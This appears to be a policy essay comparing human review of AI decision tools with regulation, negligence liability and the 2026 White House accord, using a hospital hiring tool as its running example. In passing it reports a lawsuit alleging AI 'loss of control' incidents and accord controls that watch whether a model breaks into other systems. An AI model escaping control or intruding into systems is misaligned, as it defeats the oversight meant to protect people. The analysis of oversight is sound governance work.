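The case for relying on human reviewers is that they know the work and can act quickly. A hospital recruiter who used to be a nurse may notice that the AI tool ranking applicants confuses the day and the month on foreign licences, and she can correct the ranking the same afternoon. A legislature would probably not have anticipated that mistake. The law already bars the hospital from discriminating and requires its nurses to be licensed, so on this view the hospital needs a careful recruiter more than a new law.

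The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has likewise concluded that its existing rules and guidance are sufficient for managing the risks of AI, and plans no AI-specific rules for now, according to Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*. It believes this approach best supports growth and competitiveness. The Bank of England calls its own approach "technology-agnostic", meaning that its rules don't usually require or forbid any particular technology. Tziahanas's (2026) opinion column, *Why AI guardrails need common sense built around defensibility*, also gives human pragmatism a larger role than government regulation.

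The slow pace of legislation strengthens this case. In the US House of Representatives, 11 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A Utah bill would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). But states can also move fast. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 131 AI bills that states enacted in 2025.

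The best reply is that existing law often assumes that a person makes the decision. British financial rules hold named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks this regime "does not provide a full answer", because firms sometimes use AI to replace human decisions altogether. If the hospital let its tool send rejections by itself, no recruiter would be there to notice the dates.

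Cigna's batch denials suggest that professional duties can fail even when a professional is present. Relying on competent people works best when the employer wants to find its mistakes, and works badly when the employer saves money by not looking for them.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen rely on people's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

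He argues that the evidence doesn't support any of the three approaches. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release. They mostly do so to detain people the software rated safe to release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

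Requiring review that doesn't work creates what Green calls "a false sense of security", and officials adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. His best example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court judgment that let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

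Green also objects that oversight policies shift blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation," although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because the chief chose the system and the vendors supplied it.

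In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the AI governance lawyer Htin describes a similar outcome after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin calls someone in the driver's position a "liability sponge". The driver was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had given her a job in which people predictably stop paying attention, and it could have designed the job differently.

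The hospital's recruiter could face the same problem. Her manager can blame her for ignoring the data if she overrules the ranking and the nurse she hires performs poorly, or for failing to catch the discrimination if she follows a ranking that discriminates.

Green therefore wants institutions to justify a system before they use it. In his first stage, the hospital would write a report showing that the tool suits the decision and that recruiters can oversee it. He suggests testing oversight in experiments, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. The hospital would also have to plan how to monitor recruiters' overrides after adopting the tool. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and decide whether to approve the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure since 2018 for surveillance technology,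 which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

How much the tool may do would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A tool that reads dates reliably could check a licence date almost alone, because the task needs hardly any discretion. Choosing between two good nurses needs much more, so people would make that choice, using the tool only if research showed that it improved their choices.

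The strongest objection is that this default favours unaided people, who may make worse decisions. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. Suppose the hospital's recruiters would wrongly turn away 80 good nurses in every 1,000 applicants without the tool, and 50 with it. Hiring without the tool during the experiments would then mean wrongly rejecting 30 more good nurses per 1,000 applicants. Green answers that rejecting a tool doesn't mean keeping the status quo, since an agency can reform in other ways, but the agency would still have to find a reform that works.

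Green would allow human review that experiments support, and the Swedish mammography trial is close to the kind of evidence he asks for. Such successes show that some forms of review work, but they are therefore a weaker objection to his argument than they seem. He also accepts that better design can help, but not that better review could justify a tool with an unjust purpose. For example, if a city shouldn't be tracking its residents' faces, having an officer check each match carefully doesn't justify the tracking.

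### Accountability for the whole process

Some financial regulators would place responsibility with the firm. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered overall accountability more important. Another version of the article names Iosco, the international organisation of securities regulators, instead of the Board. In that version, the regulators warn that having people oversee individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They want each firm to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have done before it used AI.

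In February, industry participants told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as firms used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down*). Their view should be treated with some caution, because firms would save money if regulators expected less review. But the regulators are asking for evidence that may be harder to provide than a reviewer's signature. Herbert Swaniker, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, says banks must be able to show "how decisions are made and who is overseeing these risks" (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*).

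At the hospital, an executive would be accountable for the choice of tool, the recruiter's workload and the results. If a year of results showed that the tool consistently ranked nurses trained abroad near the bottom, the executive could hire a second recruiter or stop using the tool. This addresses much of Green's complaint about blame, because the person accountable for a mistake has the power to prevent similar ones.

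Holding an executive accountable helps a rejected nurse only if somebody finds the mistake. Banks have supervisors who can demand records and question managers at any time. Few employers have outsiders regularly examining how they hire, so the hospital's executive might never have to explain the rankings. The regulators' approach may therefore work well for banks but poorly for most other users of AI.

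### What negligence law would ask of the hospital

Liability offers another way to make organisations careful, since someone whom they harm can sue for damages. American courts often test for negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution prevents only some of the harm, the fair comparison is between its cost and the expected loss that it would prevent.

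In the example of the nurse with the lapsed licence, suppose each hire from the top of the hospital's ranking carries a 1 in 10,000 risk that the new nurse is unfit to practise and seriously injures a patient, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss is $100 per hire. The table uses invented costs to compare two kinds of review. It uses the 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers for the quick look.

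| Review | Cost per hire | Catch rate | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at the ranking | $5 | 13.6% | $13.60 |
| Check of the licence and references | $30 | 60% | $60 |

The better check costs $25 more and prevents a further $46.40 of expected loss, so a hospital that used only the quick check would be negligent. If the loss were only $100,000, the better check would prevent a further $4.64 of expected loss, and the hospital could reasonably skip it.

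The example also shows how evidence against human review could help a careless firm. If reviewers catch few errors, the firm can argue that more of the same review would not have prevented the injury. An injured patient would have a stronger case by pointing to a specific improvement that the hospital failed to make.

Htin wants courts to define B this way, as a set of steps they can verify. He argues that B is currently often undefined. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that no doctor can see, the effort of checking each result is practically infinite, and the formula would excuse the hospital. Courts may then judge with hindsight and assume that someone was careless because an accident happened. Under his proposal, an organisation would be negligent if it had a person review AI output without designing the task for human abilities. It might have to require reviewers to give their reasons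 before seeing a score, show them when the system is uncertain, and train them on its failures.

He would also put duties on developers. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. A Texas law already protects developers who follow such a standard. However, a developer might earn this protection by documenting every step of a standard and still sell a tool that recruiters can't oversee.

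Some scholars prefer strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes even if it took reasonable care. The injured person doesn't have to prove what the manufacturer should have done. Htin objects that strict liability would burden innovation and could stifle open-source development. Htin also argues that negligence suits systems that change after release because it can require continuous monitoring.

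Negligence law would protect the hospital's patients better than its applicants. The 50 nurses near the bottom of the ranking lose wages, and American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Discrimination law might help them if most trained abroad, but they would first have to learn about the tool.

### Review and regulation on the same points

The table compares review that the hospital chooses to carry out with a law on hiring tools.

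| | Human review | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it can catch | A misread date in a file that the recruiter opens | A pattern across many applicants, or a fault that a test reveals before sale |
| Speed | The hospital can start within days | Drafting and passing a law usually takes months or years |
| Cost | The hospital pays for the recruiter's time, and applicants bear the errors she misses | Vendors and employers pay for tests and records, and taxpayers pay for inspectors |
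| Firms that would not act voluntarily | It doesn't reach them | It covers them if they fall within its definitions |
| Enforcement | Managers check the recruiter, if anyone does | A regulator can investigate and impose fines |
| Typical failure | The recruiter approves the ranking without assessing it | Firms avoid the definitions, or nobody checks whether they comply |

Regulation has its biggest advantage over human review when many organisations use the same tool. If 200 hospitals use it and each has 1,000 applicants, it wrongly ranks 10,000 nurses near the bottom. Recruiters would need 20,000 hours to spend six minutes on each application, and if they caught 60% of the errors, 4,000 would remain. A law requiring the vendor to test the tool on licences from different countries could prevent nearly all 10,000 errors, perhaps with a few hundred hours of work. Htin makes the same point about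 developers in general, citing the legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

Human review is better at accounting for facts that no test would include. A recruiter, for example, might know that the graduates of a local nursing college all have a gap in their training because the college closed for a year after a flood. Regulation can also support review by requiring organisations to have competent reviewers, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

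Industry's main argument against regulation is its cost, particularly when states make different rules. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, said at a December 2026 panel that inconsistent requirements especially burden small businesses and could drive some services out of a state. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress could make the rules consistent by matching the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, the legislator behind Utah's failed bill, opposed a three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

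CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth and is of little use for estimating what the hospital or its vendor would pay to follow a rule.

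The scarcity of published audits in New York City suggests that regulation's advantage in coverage is partly theoretical, because a law reaches unwilling firms only if someone can find them.

### The White House accord

A middle course is for companies to promise outside checks without a law that compels them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

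- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

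The accord has people check the system rather than each output, much as the financial regulators recommend. Vendors of hiring tools could adopt a similar accord. An outside auditor could test a tool on applications with known errors and report the results to the vendor's board. But vendors that refused to join would face no penalty, and those that joined could choose a lenient auditor.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, makes the second criticism of the accord itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from formal qualifications, but the accord does leave these points open. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, it also names no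 common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Developing them together carries a legal risk, since plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

OpenAI has since taken the most visible step, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord. It promised the evaluators access to unreleased models, source code, training data and staff when an evaluation requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.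 Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but objects that the terms fall short of a pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Nobody can compel OpenAI to keep that pledge, which is the main weakness of a voluntary scheme. Existing law still applies, however. Shortly before OpenAI announced the agreements, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

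On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set dates for some of the remaining steps. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. These dates make missed commitments easier to notice but add no penalty for them.

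Congress may eventually make some of this compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, includes independent evaluation, but only for developers of the very largest models, so few if any vendors of hiring tools would have to comply. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for safety rules, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

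### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Researchers could settle some of these disagreements with evidence. The hospital could plant 100 applications with known errors over six months and count how many its recruiters catch in their ordinary work. Catching 95 would largely answer Green's doubts about review for that tool, while catching only 15 would seriously weaken the argument for relying on competent people, however experienced the recruiters were.

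Compliance with regulation can also be checked. Searching employers' websites didn't show whether firms in New York City complied, but an inspector who could ask a random sample of employers which tools they use would soon find out. The cost of regulation can be measured too, and a survey of what vendors spend on audits would be more useful than a forecast of national tax revenue.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose the hospital's recruiters wrongly reject 80 nurses, spread across all applicants, and with the tool the hospital wrongly rejects only 50, nearly all of them trained abroad. The total number of mistakes falls, but more nurses trained abroad are wrongly rejected than before. An experiment can measure this change but can't settle whether the hospital should accept it.

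People also disagree about who should bear the risk while the facts are uncertain. Under Green's approval process, delay harms the people a good tool would have helped. If the hospital adopts the tool at once, the tool's errors harm the applicants it misjudges, few of whom will have agreed to the experiment. The choice between negligence and strict liability raises the same question. If an unfit nurse injures a patient even though the hospital and the vendor both took reasonable care, the patient bears the loss under negligence law. Strict liability for a defective tool would put the loss on the vendor, which can spread the cost across all its customers.
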